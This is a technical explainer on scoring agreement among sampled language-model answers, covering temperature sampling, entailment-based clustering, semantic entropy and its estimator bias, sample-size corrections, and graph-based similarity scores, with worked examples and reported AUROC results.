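# Scoring agreement among sampled language-model answers with entailment checks and hidden-state similarity

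## Why sampled answers are compared and what the comparison needs

Large language models, the programs that generate text for chat assistants such as ChatGPT, write false answers as fluently as true ones, so an answer's style is a poor guide to whether it is right. One family of methods instead involves asking the model the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree. If nine of ten answers name the same city, there is some reason to trust that answer. There is much less if the ten answers name six different cities.

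*A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sorts these methods into four families. One prompts the model for a confidence estimate, and another uses the model's internal numbers, such as the probabilities of the words it produced. The other two compare several answers, one by averaging their similarities and the other by grouping answers with the same meaning. Some methods in the survey also reword the question between attempts, but here *sampled answers* means several answers from one model to one unchanged question, which differ only through random choice. Generating ten of them takes about ten times the computation of generating one. Comparing them also requires deciding whether two differently worded answers agree.

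### How a model draws an answer

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, often three or four characters long. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The software picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. It stops at an end marker or at a preset length. The probability of a whole answer $s$ to a question $x$ is therefore a product over its tokens,

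$$p(s \mid x)=\prod_i p(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x),$$

where $s_i$ is the $i$-th token and $s_{<i}$ stands for all the tokens before it.

Temperature controls how adventurous the random choice is. The software divides each token's score $z_i$ by the temperature $T$ before it applies softmax:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The top token's probability rises to 0.87 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 0.51 at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the top token is always chosen. This produces the *greedy* answer, which is the same every time the question is repeated.

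The spread of a set of answers depends partly on the sampling temperature, which the experimenter picks. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample at temperature 1, exclude very improbable tokens, and draw one extra answer at 0.1 to represent the model's best attempt. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, sample at 0.5 and use the greedy answer as the best attempt.

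Each token a model samples affects which tokens are likely to follow. Asked for the capital of France, a model might start with "Paris" in one run and "It's" in another, then finish the second answer with "Paris" as well. These answers make the same claim in different words. But if "Rome" also has a fair probability after "It's", the next draw determines which city the answer names. The sampling procedure doesn't distinguish draws that change the phrasing from draws that change the claim, since both are choices among tokens.

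Nobody can list all the possible answers and add up their probabilities, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ different strings of ten tokens. Researchers instead sample a handful of answers and use them to estimate the whole distribution.

### Why matching words is not enough

The simplest test of agreement is exact matching, which counts two answers as the same only if they are the same string. By that test, "Paris" differs from "It's Paris" as much as it differs from "Rome".

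Counting shared words looks like an improvement. ROUGE-L, a score that researchers first used to grade automatic summaries, finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. It divides the length of that sequence by the length of each text in turn and takes the harmonic mean of the two fractions. "Paris" and "It's Paris" share one word, which is all of the first answer and half of the second, so the score is 0.67. The same arithmetic for a few more pairs gives this:

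| Pair of answers | ROUGE-L | Same claim? |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" / "It's Paris" | 0.67 | yes |
| "Paris" / "Rome" | 0 | no |
| "It's Paris" / "It's Rome" | 0.50 | no |
| "Paris" / "The capital of France is Paris" | 0.29 | yes |
| "The capital of France is Paris" / "The capital of France is Rome" | 0.83 | no |

The two answers in the table's highest-scoring pair contradict each other. No threshold fixes this, because any threshold low enough to accept the fourth pair also accepts the fifth. Word overlap gives every word equal weight, but answers that disagree often differ in a single word.

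The damage carries over to any measure of spread. The usual measure is entropy, which expresses how unpredictable a draw from a probability distribution is. It is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. For outcomes with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ the formula is

$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log p_i .$$

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, show the problem with an invented example. A model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.94, not far below the three-outcome maximum of 1.10. If "It's Paris" replaces "Rome" with the same probability, the entropy over strings is still 0.94, although the model now puts 0.9 of its probability on a single claim. Adding the probabilities of the two Paris answers first lowers the entropy to 0.33. Users want this lower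 figure, and computing it requires a way to recognise that "Paris" and "It's Paris" make the same claim.

### Natural language inference

One candidate comes from *natural language inference* (NLI), an older language-processing task of labelling the relation between two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, as entailment, neutral or contradiction. A standard source of examples is MNLI, a collection of about 433,000 pairs built from ten kinds of written and spoken English. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) describes how it was made. Paid annotators were asked to write three new sentences for each premise: one definitely correct if the premise holds, one that might be correct, and one definitely incorrect.

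In their examples, the premise "At 8:34, the Boston Center controller received a third transmission from American 11" entails "The Boston Center controller got a third transmission from American 11." "Met my first girlfriend that way" contradicts "I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later." "I am a lacto-vegetarian" is neutral towards "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy", since a person can avoid meat and eat dairy without being that fond of cheese.

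The labels are looser than those of formal logic because they record what an ordinary reader would take to follow, and readers differ. Four further annotators labelled the vegetarian pair, and one chose entailment. Williams and colleagues had part of MNLI relabelled in this way, and all five labels agreed for only 58.2% of those pairs. A model trained on such data learns to imitate human judgements, which are not always clear-cut.

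Researchers who compare sampled answers often use DeBERTa for this job. He, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *DeBERTa*, first trained the network to fill in hidden words in ordinary text. Further training on MNLI, known as fine-tuning, turns it into an NLI model. It takes the premise and the hypothesis, separated by a special token, and outputs a score for each of the three labels. The label with the highest score is the model's prediction. DeBERTa is small by current standards, though two papers that use it overstate its size. Kuhn and colleagues, and later Farquhar and colleagues, say DeBERTa-large has 1.5 billion parameters, but He and colleagues give that figure for a bigger version with twice as many layers.

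A bare answer such as "Paris" is not a statement, so it entails nothing without the question. Kuhn and colleagues therefore put the question in front of each answer before they pass the pair to DeBERTa. With the question included, "Paris" entails "The capital of France is Paris". A general-purpose language model can also check entailment if a prompt gives it the question and both answers and asks for one of the three labels. Farquhar and colleagues try both kinds of judge. The term *entailment judge* covers either.

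One sentence can entail another without being entailed by it. The documentation for Hugging Face's *nli-deberta-v3-large*, a DeBERTa model, gives the pair "A man is eating pizza" and "A man eats something". The first entails the second, but the second does not entail the first, because the man may be eating soup. The same is true whenever one answer to a question is more specific than another. For example, "in Paris, in 1889" entails "in Paris", but "in Paris" does not entail "in Paris, in 1889". Entailment in one direction therefore shows only that one answer contains the other, not that they are equivalent.

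### Hidden states and cosine similarity

Another candidate, hidden-state similarity, needs no second model to read the answers. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers for that token, called the token's *hidden state* at that layer. DeBERTa-large has 24 layers and 1,024 numbers in each hidden state, and the models that write answers have the same general structure, often with longer lists. Training shapes these numbers so that later layers can use them to predict text, and they come to carry information about the text's meaning as well as its wording.

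An answer of twenty tokens has twenty hidden states at each layer, but comparing whole answers requires one vector per answer. A common choice is the hidden state of the last token, because in a model that writes from left to right, only that state can draw on the whole answer. An alternative is to average the hidden states of all the tokens. Methods also differ in which layer they use. Xia and colleagues describe a method that takes its vectors from the middle of the model, while Tan and colleagues, who train a classifier on hidden states to detect errors, use the last token and pick whichever layer works best on held-out data. All these methods require access to the model's internals, which a company that sells answers through an online service may well withhold.

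Once each answer is a vector, the usual comparison is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the denominator is the product of the two vectors' lengths, so doubling every entry of one vector does not change the result. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine similarity of 24/25, or 0.96.

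Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it cannot show which of two answers is more specific. It also has no label for contradiction. Contradictory answers such as "Paris" and "Rome" may well have similar vectors, since both are European capitals and the model learned its vectors by training to predict text. The formula does not guarantee that the distance between two vectors follows the difference between two claims, so this has to be tested by experiment.

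### Right answers, wrong answers and AUROC

Any score of spread is useful here only if wrong answers tend to get higher scores than right ones. The standard measure of this is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one.

AUROC is the fraction of pairs of one wrong and one right answer in which the wrong answer has the higher uncertainty score. If two right answers score 0.1 and 0.6 and two wrong answers score 0.5 and 0.9, three of the four pairs are in the correct order, so the AUROC is 0.75. The exception is the wrong answer at 0.5 paired with the right answer at 0.6. A score unrelated to correctness would get an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect one gets 1. A value below 0.5 means that the score tends to rank right answers as more doubtful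 than wrong ones. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a good value does not show at what score a user should stop trusting an answer.

Testing an agreement score also requires deciding which answers are right. Researchers usually do this by comparing the model's answer with a reference answer, and Tan and colleagues use a language model to judge whether the two are equivalent. Computing the score and testing it therefore both require recognising the same claim in different words.

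Wrong answers differ in how much they vary across samples. Farquhar and colleagues use the word *confabulation* for an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that starts the sequence of random choices. In their example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the incorrect G12D, under identical instructions. They distinguish confabulations from errors that a model repeats each time, for instance because its training data contained a common misconception or because its reasoning fails systematically.

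Tan and colleagues formally define the steady kind of error. An error is *self-consistent* if the greedy answer is wrong and all $k$ sampled answers are equivalent to it. They set $k$ to fifteen and test equivalence by entailment in both directions. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) restates this definition. The definition is strict, because a model that gives the same wrong answer with probability 0.95 on each draw will give it in all fifteen samples only 46% of the time, and a single differing sample or a mistake by the entailment judge moves the error into the other class. Under a looser and more robust definition, a *consistent error* is a wrong answer that the model gives in nearly every sample. The entropy of the samples is then close to zero, as it is when the model gives a right answer just as steadily.

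Researchers define agreement between sampled answers in three ways. Some say two answers agree when each entails the other, group the answers on that basis, and use semantic entropy to measure the spread across groups. Others treat agreement as a matter of degree and assign each pair of answers a number. A third approach is to compare the hidden states of the model that wrote the answers, as in EigenScore.

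Four disputes apply to all of these views. Entailment judges may treat differently worded versions of the same answer as different answers. Long answers make many claims, and researchers differ on whether to compare them whole or claim by claim. A score that seems to measure meaning may instead measure answer length. It is also unclear how closely agreement is related to truth, since answers may agree because the model is right or because it makes the same mistake every time.

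## The view that two answers agree when each entails the other

In most machine learning tasks, the possible outputs exclude one another, so a photograph in class 17 is not also in class 29. But in free text, the same claim can be worded in many ways. Kuhn and colleagues therefore measure uncertainty over meanings, which requires a rule for deciding when two strings mean the same thing.

Their rule is mutual entailment. Two answers mean the same thing if a reader could infer each from the other, given the question. In strict logic this is an equivalence relation, which means that it has three properties. Every answer matches itself, the order of a pair makes no difference, and if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. The last property is called transitivity. Any relation with these properties sorts all possible answers into separate classes, one for each meaning, and the probability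 of a meaning is then the total probability of the strings in its class:

$$p(c \mid x)=\sum_{s\in c} p(s \mid x)$$

Semantic entropy is the entropy of this distribution over meanings. The method appealed largely because it needs no labelled examples and no extra training of the model that writes the answers. It does need an entailment judge, and in practice it has only a handful of the possible answers to sort.

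### Sorting answers into clusters

The procedure takes the sampled answers one at a time and groups them by meaning. The first answer starts a cluster. The judge compares each later answer with one member of an existing cluster, with the question placed before each of the two answers. It checks whether the old answer entails the new one, and then whether the new one entails the old one. If both verdicts are "entailment", the new answer joins the cluster. If either verdict is "neutral" or "contradiction", the judge compares the new answer with a member of the next cluster. An answer that matches no cluster starts its own.

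Suppose a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris", "It's Paris", "London" and "France's capital is Paris", in that order. "Paris" starts a cluster, and "It's Paris" joins it. "London" doesn't match "Paris", so it starts a second cluster. The algorithm compares the last answer only with "Paris", because it always uses the oldest member to represent a cluster. Farquhar and colleagues call that choice arbitrary and justify it by transitivity, since an answer that matches one member should match them all.

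Real judges are not perfectly transitive, as Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge. They make mistakes and sometimes accept pairs that are only nearly equivalent, so the result can depend on the order of the answers. Suppose a judge accepts the pair A and B and the pair B and C, but rejects A and C. If the answers arrive in the order A, B, C, then B joins A's cluster, but C is compared only with A and starts a new cluster. If B arrives first, all three end up together. Kuhn and colleagues found most cases in their outputs clear-cut, so they left the problem for later clustering algorithms.

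Even a perfectly accurate judge would not settle how finely to distinguish meanings. Farquhar and colleagues asked LLaMA 2 Chat 70B, a model from Meta, when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. It answered "1 October 1998", which is consistent with the reference answer of 1998. Some of its sampled answers gave the full date and some only the year. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the algorithm put them in separate clusters and the method flagged a correct answer as a probable confabulation. The algorithm followed its rule correctly, since the two answers make different claims, but the difference probably doesn't matter to someone who asks this question.

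The number of comparisons depends on how much the answers vary. If $M$ answers have $M$ different meanings, all $M(M-1)/2$ pairs need checking. Ten such answers give 45 pairs, or 90 verdicts, since each pair is checked in both directions. If all ten agree, nine pairs are enough. If they form four clusters, the maximum is 30 pairs. Kuhn and colleagues regard this amount of computation as small, because one check with DeBERTa takes less time than their main model needs to generate a single token. The amount changes if the judge is itself a large language model. Farquhar and colleagues nevertheless chose GPT-3.5, one of the models behind ChatGPT, because its verdicts agreed well with those of human raters. How well either kind of judge performs is disputed.

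### Two formulas for semantic entropy

With the clusters in hand, the definition of semantic entropy is

$$SE(x)=-\sum_c p(c\mid x)\log p(c\mid x).$$

In the earlier example, merging "Paris" and "It's Paris" gives probabilities of 0.9 for Paris and 0.1 for London. These contribute 0.095 and 0.230 to the entropy, for a total of 0.33, down from 0.94 when each distinct string counts as a separate answer.

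This calculation assumes that the list of meanings is complete. A sample gives only some of them, so the entropy has to be estimated, and the formula that Kuhn and colleagues published for this in 2023 does not give 0.33. It averages the log-probabilities of the distinct clusters in the sample, with equal weight for each:

$$SE(x)\approx-\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i=1}^{|C|}\log p(C_i\mid x)$$

Here $|C|$ is the number of clusters. For the merged example, the formula gives half of 0.105 plus 2.303, or 1.20. No distribution over two outcomes can have an entropy above 0.69, so 1.20 cannot be right. The formula also moves in the wrong direction as probability concentrates on one answer. If Paris has probability 0.99 and London 0.01, the true entropy is 0.06, but the formula gives 2.31 whenever London appears in the sample.

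Kuhn and colleagues describe their formula as an unbiased estimator, but Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024) explain in *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models* why its estimates are biased. An average of log-probabilities estimates entropy without bias if it has one term for every random draw, because common meanings then contribute many terms. For example, ten draws with nine answers of Paris and one of London would give nine small terms and one large one, which average 0.33. But the published code lists each distinct cluster once, so a meaning that came up once counts as much as one that came up nine times.

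The 2024 paper by Farquhar and colleagues, two of whom had also written the 2023 paper with Kuhn, weights each cluster by its probability:

$$SE(x)\approx-\sum_{i=1}^{|C|}P(C_i\mid x)\log P(C_i\mid x),\qquad P(C_i\mid x)=\frac{p(C_i\mid x)}{\sum_j p(C_j\mid x)}$$

The division makes the probabilities of the observed clusters add up to 1. In the merged Paris example they already add up to 1, and the result is 0.33.

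Aichberger and colleagues measured what the correction was worth. They ran both kinds of estimator on OPT, the family of open models from Meta that Kuhn and colleagues had used, with ten answers per question. These are the AUROC values for the version with 30 billion parameters:

| Question set | Typical answer | Equal weights | Probability weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | a word or short phrase | 0.817 | 0.831 |
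| CoQA | short to medium | 0.745 | 0.767 |
| TruthfulQA | a whole sentence | 0.438 | 0.864 |

The faulty formula did only slightly worse on short answers, but on TruthfulQA it did worse than chance for three of the four model sizes. The comparison doesn't quite test the 2024 formula, because Aichberger and colleagues normalised the probability outside the logarithm but not inside it, a variant that has less theory behind it but gave them better results. Still, the gap on TruthfulQA is large enough to justify checking which formula produced any result reported as semantic entropy.

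### Length normalisation and the discrete version

The probability of an answer is a product over its tokens, so it shrinks as the answer gets longer. If every token has probability 0.9, a three-token answer has probability 0.73 and a twenty-token answer 0.12, though the model was equally sure of each step. Long answers therefore contribute more to an entropy simply because they are long. The usual remedy is to replace the sum of the log-probabilities with their average,

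$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(s_i\mid s_{<i},x),$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens. Both answers then score 0.9.

Kuhn and colleagues interpret this step as an assumption that the expected uncertainty of an answer does not depend on its length. That is sometimes roughly true, but on a quiz where the right answer is nearly always a name, a long reply may well indicate uncertainty, and normalising removes that information. They found that the step made a large difference on CoQA, where answers vary in length, and none on TriviaQA. Farquhar and colleagues also use it, and concede that it has "little theoretical justification in the literature".

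After normalisation, the numbers are no longer probabilities of drawing an answer, and they can add up to more than 1. For example, two paraphrases that score 0.8 each give their cluster a total of 1.6, which makes its term in the entropy formula negative. The 2024 formula therefore divides each cluster's total by the sum over all clusters. If the only other cluster scores 0.4, the shares become 0.8 and 0.2, and the entropy is 0.50.

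Companies that sell model access don't always reveal token probabilities. GPT-4's weren't available when Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments, so they also proposed *discrete semantic entropy*, which uses the share of samples in each cluster as its probability. Nine answers of Paris and one of London give shares of 0.9 and 0.1, and again an entropy of 0.33. Ten answers split into clusters of seven, two and one give an entropy of 0.80. This method doesn't use length normalisation because it doesn't use token probabilities.

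Counting the answers in each cluster gives nearly the same cluster probabilities as using the exact probabilities that the model computes. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, compared the two sets of cluster probabilities for five models on four question sets. The total variation distance between them, the largest difference in the probability they assign to any group of clusters, averaged between 0.001 and 0.053. The exact probabilities help mainly when a very rare meaning happens to be sampled, because a count of one in ten doesn't show how rare it is.

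### The original results on short answers

Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on about 8,000 questions each from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that the model had to answer from memory, and CoQA, where it also got a paragraph containing the answer. They drew ten answers per question. The model's main answer counted as right if its ROUGE-L score against the reference exceeded 0.3. That is a loose criterion, so they checked 200 answers from each set by hand, and it agreed with human judgement for 96% of them on TriviaQA and 89% on CoQA. The largest OPT model, with 30 billion parameters, produced these figures:

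| | TriviaQA | CoQA |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 50.6% | 82.3% |
| Average number of meanings, right answers | 1.89 | 1.27 |
| Average number of meanings, wrong answers | 3.89 | 1.77 |
| AUROC of the number of meanings | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| AUROC of string entropy, length-normalised | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| AUROC of semantic entropy | 0.83 | 0.77 |

When the model was wrong about a trivia question, its ten answers contained about twice as many distinct meanings as when it was right. Counting the meanings alone gave an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA, so most of the signal there comes from the clustering, and the entropy formula adds a little. The advantage over string entropy was modest, at about 0.03 on TriviaQA and 0.01 on CoQA. It grew with model size and the number of samples, although trials on CoQA with up to twenty samples showed no significant gain beyond ten. These results use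 the equal-weight formula, so they probably understate how well the method could work.

A temperature of 0.5 worked best on both question sets, as a compromise between accurate and varied answers. At 1.5, many answers to CoQA questions were nonsensical strings of words from the paragraph. The judge could no longer sort them reliably, and string entropy did better than semantic entropy.

The 2024 experiments are broader. Farquhar and colleagues used six chat models from three families (LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral), with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. The questions came from five sets covering trivia, Wikipedia passages, biomedicine, Google searches and school arithmetic, with 400 test questions from each. They withheld the supporting passages, because with them the models made too few mistakes to study. Answers were full sentences of about 96 characters on average, and GPT-4 decided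 whether each was right. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, the AUROC values were as follows:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| String entropy, length-normalised | 0.691 |
| Supervised probe | 0.687 |

P(True) is the probability that the model gives to "true" when asked whether its main answer is true. The prompt includes the model's sampled answers and up to 20 solved examples. The supervised probe is a logistic regression that predicts from the model's final hidden state whether the answer is right. It must be trained on questions with known answers, and it does worse on questions from a different source than the training questions.

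Semantic entropy's lead over string entropy is about 0.10 here, several times what it was in 2023. One plausible reason is that a sentence has more paraphrases than a single word, and string entropy counts each one as uncertainty. In one example, LLaMA 2 Chat 70B said in three different ways that refineries and power plants belong to the industrial sector of construction. String entropy flagged the answer, while semantic entropy correctly did not. When asked what the protein STARD10 does, the same model gave a different function each time, and both methods flagged it. But the formula, the models and the judge had also changed, so the larger lead can't be attributed to any single change.

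Semantic entropy averaged between 0.78 and 0.81 for every model family and size. P(True) seemed to improve as models grew, and Farquhar and colleagues allow that it might catch up in very capable ones. All these models are now several generations old, so the results are weak evidence of how far ahead semantic entropy would be today. The test is also harder than detecting confabulations, the method's stated purpose, because it covers all wrong answers, including consistent errors that semantic entropy cannot detect. Farquhar and colleagues therefore treat the results as a lower bound on how well the method finds confabulations. They extended the discrete version to biographies by splitting each text into separate claims, which raises problems that short answers don't have.

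### Why ten answers understate the entropy

Ten answers can contain at most ten meanings, so discrete semantic entropy computed from them cannot exceed $\log 10$, or 2.30. If a model spreads its probability evenly over fifty meanings, the true entropy is 3.91, and any estimate from ten answers will be too low by at least 1.61.

The problem also occurs in less extreme cases. In the Paris example, London has probability 0.1, and ten samples miss it 35% of the time, which makes the estimate zero. Sometimes London appears two or three times and the estimate is too high, but this doesn't happen often enough to compensate. Averaged over all possible samples of ten, discrete semantic entropy is 0.27, while the true value is 0.33. Statisticians have known about this bias since the 1950s. It also affects the probability-weighted formula, because that formula too adds up only the meanings in the sample.

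McCabe and colleagues approach it as an ecologist would. Someone who catches ten butterflies of four species wants to know how many species live in the meadow, and the best clue is the number of species caught only once. If there are many of these, there are probably more still to find. The Good–Turing method turns this into an estimate of coverage, which is $1-f_1/n$ for $n$ samples with $f_1$ meanings that occur exactly once. McCabe and colleagues treat coverage as the fraction of all meanings that the sample contains. If the sample has $k$ meanings, the estimated total is then

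$$\widehat{|S|}=\frac{kn}{n-f_1}.$$

The *semantic alphabet size* is the estimated total number of meanings, including any missing from the sample. For ten answers in clusters of five, three, one and one, coverage is 0.8 and the estimated total is five meanings, one more than the sample contains.

Correcting the entropy takes another step, which ecologists know as the Chao–Shen estimator. With $\hat p_i$ for the share of samples in cluster $i$ and $\hat C$ for coverage, it is

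$$\hat H=-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\hat C\hat p_i\log(\hat C\hat p_i)}{1-(1-\hat C\hat p_i)^n}.$$

Multiplying each share by the coverage leaves some probability for the unseen meanings. The denominator is the probability that a meaning with that share appears at least once in $n$ samples. Dividing by it gives extra weight to the rare meanings in the sample, to make up for similar ones that the sample missed. In the example, the entropy rises from 1.17 to 1.45.

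Good–Turing adds nothing to the observed number of meanings if none occurs exactly once, and its formula divides by zero if all ten answers differ. McCabe and colleagues therefore combine it with another estimate of the number of meanings, based on the strength of entailment between every pair of answers. Their hybrid uses the larger estimate, or the pairwise one alone if all the answers differ, and sets the coverage to $k$ divided by that number.

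The true value is unknown, so they tested this against the probability-weighted semantic entropy of 100 samples, after checking that the later samples added little information. The table gives the mean squared error of estimates from ten samples, as a range over five models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters. POTATO is their own set of 131 questions with several right answers each, such as a request to name a piece by Beethoven.

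| Question set | Uncorrected | Chao–Shen with Good–Turing | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.09–0.68 | 0.08–0.56 | 0.06–0.45 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.18–1.43 | 0.15–0.91 | 0.12–0.75 |
| POTATO | 0.35–1.91 | 0.29–1.58 | 0.24–0.73 |
| BioASQ | 1.64–2.04 | 0.96–1.31 | 0.69–0.83 |

The hybrid had the lowest error for every model on every question set. The improvement was largest for BioASQ, a biomedical set whose questions can have up to fifteen reference answers. Without the correction, the error there for Google's Gemma-3 was 1.79, meaning that the estimate was typically off by about 1.3, more than half the largest value that ten samples can give. The correction can also overshoot. On three POTATO questions, Gemma-3 produced a very rare second meaning among the first ten answers, and the hybrid estimate was about ten times too high. A judge that splits paraphrases into separate clusters also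 raises the entropy, and a sampling correction cannot fix that error.

Aichberger and colleagues search for the missing meanings instead of estimating how many there are. Their method starts from one answer and uses an NLI model to find the token whose replacement would do most to make the new answer contradict the original. It replaces that token with one that is reasonably likely under the language model, then lets the model finish the sentence. For example, a model asked who proposed the theory of relativity might answer "Albert Einstein did". The method replaces "Einstein" with "Schweitzer". An uncertain model may then credit Schweitzer with the theory, while a confident one may write that Schweitzer didn't, but Einstein did. The method weights each resulting answer by the probability of the inserted token, so an unlikely swap doesn't inflate the entropy. The derivation of that weight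 depends on what Aichberger and colleagues call a strong assumption about where the swaps occur.

On CoQA, the search found 74% more clusters in ten answers than ordinary sampling did. The effect on detecting wrong answers depended on the questions. With the largest OPT model, AUROC rose from 0.864 to 0.927 on TruthfulQA. It rose only from 0.831 to 0.840 on TriviaQA and from 0.767 to 0.768 on CoQA, where short factual answers may have few further meanings worth finding.

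A more accurate entropy estimate does not necessarily detect wrong answers better, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A correction that raised every score by the same amount would leave the AUROC unchanged. McCabe and colleagues ranked eleven methods by how well they picked out wrong answers from the same five models on three of the question sets. They compared the methods in pairs and allowed for the statistical error in each AUROC. The hybrid entropy came fourth or fifth. Uncorrected semantic entropy, with or without token probabilities, could only be placed between seventh and eleventh.

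String entropy came third or fourth in that ranking, although Farquhar and colleagues had found it far behind. This raises doubts about the whole approach. McCabe and colleagues used newer models and a small NLI judge that saw the answers without the question, and they reported ranks, which don't show how large the gaps are. Any of these differences might account for the reversal, but the 2024 lead over string entropy doesn't carry over to every set-up.

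Three methods could plausibly be ranked first. One was the hybrid estimate of the number of meanings, which uses no entropy formula. The other two, a pairwise estimate of the number of meanings and Kernel Language Entropy, work directly from how strongly each pair of answers is related, without sorting answers into clusters.

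## The view that agreement comes in degrees

Sorting answers into clusters requires a yes-or-no decision about whether each pair belongs together. Asked which city had Zeus as its patron god, a model might answer "Olympia" in one run and "Greece" in another. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023) point out in *Generating with Confidence* that these answers are neither the same nor completely different. A clustering algorithm still has to merge or separate them, and if it separates them, the pair adds as much to the semantic entropy as "Olympia" and "Corinth" would.

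*Beyond Semantic Entropy* (Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) argues that semantic entropy ignores both the distance between clusters and how closely the answers within each one agree. If each of ten answers gets its own cluster, discrete semantic entropy is 2.30, whether the answers are near-paraphrases or have nothing in common. Such separate clusters become more common as answers get longer. On five sets of questions, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3-mini averaged 4.1 and 4.9 words per answer, while the older Llama-2-7B averaged 2.3.

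An NLI model gives a probability to each of its three labels, but clustering keeps only the most probable label. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli et al., 2026) describes entailment checks, prompted language models and vector similarity as different ways to define a relation between two answers. That relation can be all-or-nothing or take any value from 0 to 1. The methods below keep the intermediate values and differ in how they turn a table of pairwise similarities into one score.

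### A weighted graph of answers

Lin and colleagues treat the answers as points in a graph and connect every pair with a weighted edge. The weight $w_{ij}$ is the average of the two entailment probabilities that DeBERTa outputs for the pair, one for each order. It lies between 0 and 1, and an answer's weight with itself is 1 or very close to it. The method needs only the text of the answers, so it also works on models whose token probabilities are unavailable.

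They also tried 1 minus the probability of contradiction as the weight, which did worse. One of their examples suggests why. Asked why the plague that struck Athens was so devastating, a model gave answers that included "a large flock of birds" and "Soldiers returning from battle". These answers neither contradict nor entail each other, so the contradiction-based weights indicated low uncertainty, while the entailment-based weights correctly indicated high uncertainty.

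The simplest score uses the *degree* of each answer, which is the sum of its weights, $d_i=\sum_j w_{ij}$. With $m$ answers, the degree score is the average dissimilarity over all pairs:

$$U_{\text{Deg}}=\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j}(1-w_{ij})$$

For nine answers of Paris and one of London, with weights of 1 within each city and 0 between them, the degree-based uncertainty is 0.18. The degree also gives each answer its own confidence, $d_i/m$, which is 0.9 for a Paris answer and 0.1 for the London one. Entropy can't do this because it gives a single score for the whole question.

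The eigenvalue score is a graded count of meanings. It starts from the *graph Laplacian*,

$$L=I-D^{-1/2}WD^{-1/2},$$

where $W$ is the table of weights, $D$ has the degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and $I$ is the identity matrix. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only stretches or shrinks, and its eigenvalue is the factor. If $L$ has eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_m$, the score is

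$$U_{\text{EigV}}=\sum_{k=1}^{m}\max(0,\,1-\lambda_k).$$

Suppose all weights are 0 or 1, and every answer matches all the others in its cluster and none outside it. In a cluster of $n$ answers, each degree is $n$, so the cluster's block of $D^{-1/2}WD^{-1/2}$ has $1/n$ in every entry. This block leaves a vector of equal entries unchanged, which gives an eigenvalue of 1. It maps any vector whose entries sum to 0 to the zero vector, which gives $n-1$ eigenvalues of 0. Subtracting the block from the identity swaps these values, so the cluster gives $L$ one eigenvalue of 0 and $n-1$ eigenvalues of 1. Only the eigenvalue of 0 adds to the score, and it adds 1, so the total score is the number of clusters.

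The score is still useful when the judge isn't transitive. If the judge accepts A with B and B with C, but not A with C, the Laplacian has eigenvalues of 0, 0.5 and 1.17, so the score is 1.5 whatever the order of the answers. Two answers with similarity $s$ score $2/(1+s)$, which falls smoothly from 2 to 1 as they become more alike.

The eigenvalue and degree scores are more closely related than they look. The eigenvalues of any matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, so as long as no eigenvalue of $L$ exceeds 1, the eigenvalue score equals $\sum_i 1/d_i$, which depends only on the degrees.

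A third score, eccentricity, takes the few eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues and uses their entries as coordinates for the answers. Each answer's distance from the centre measures its doubtfulness, and the score for the question is the square root of the sum of the squared distances. With two eigenvectors, the nine Paris answers each lie 0.11 from the centre and the London answer lies 0.95 away.

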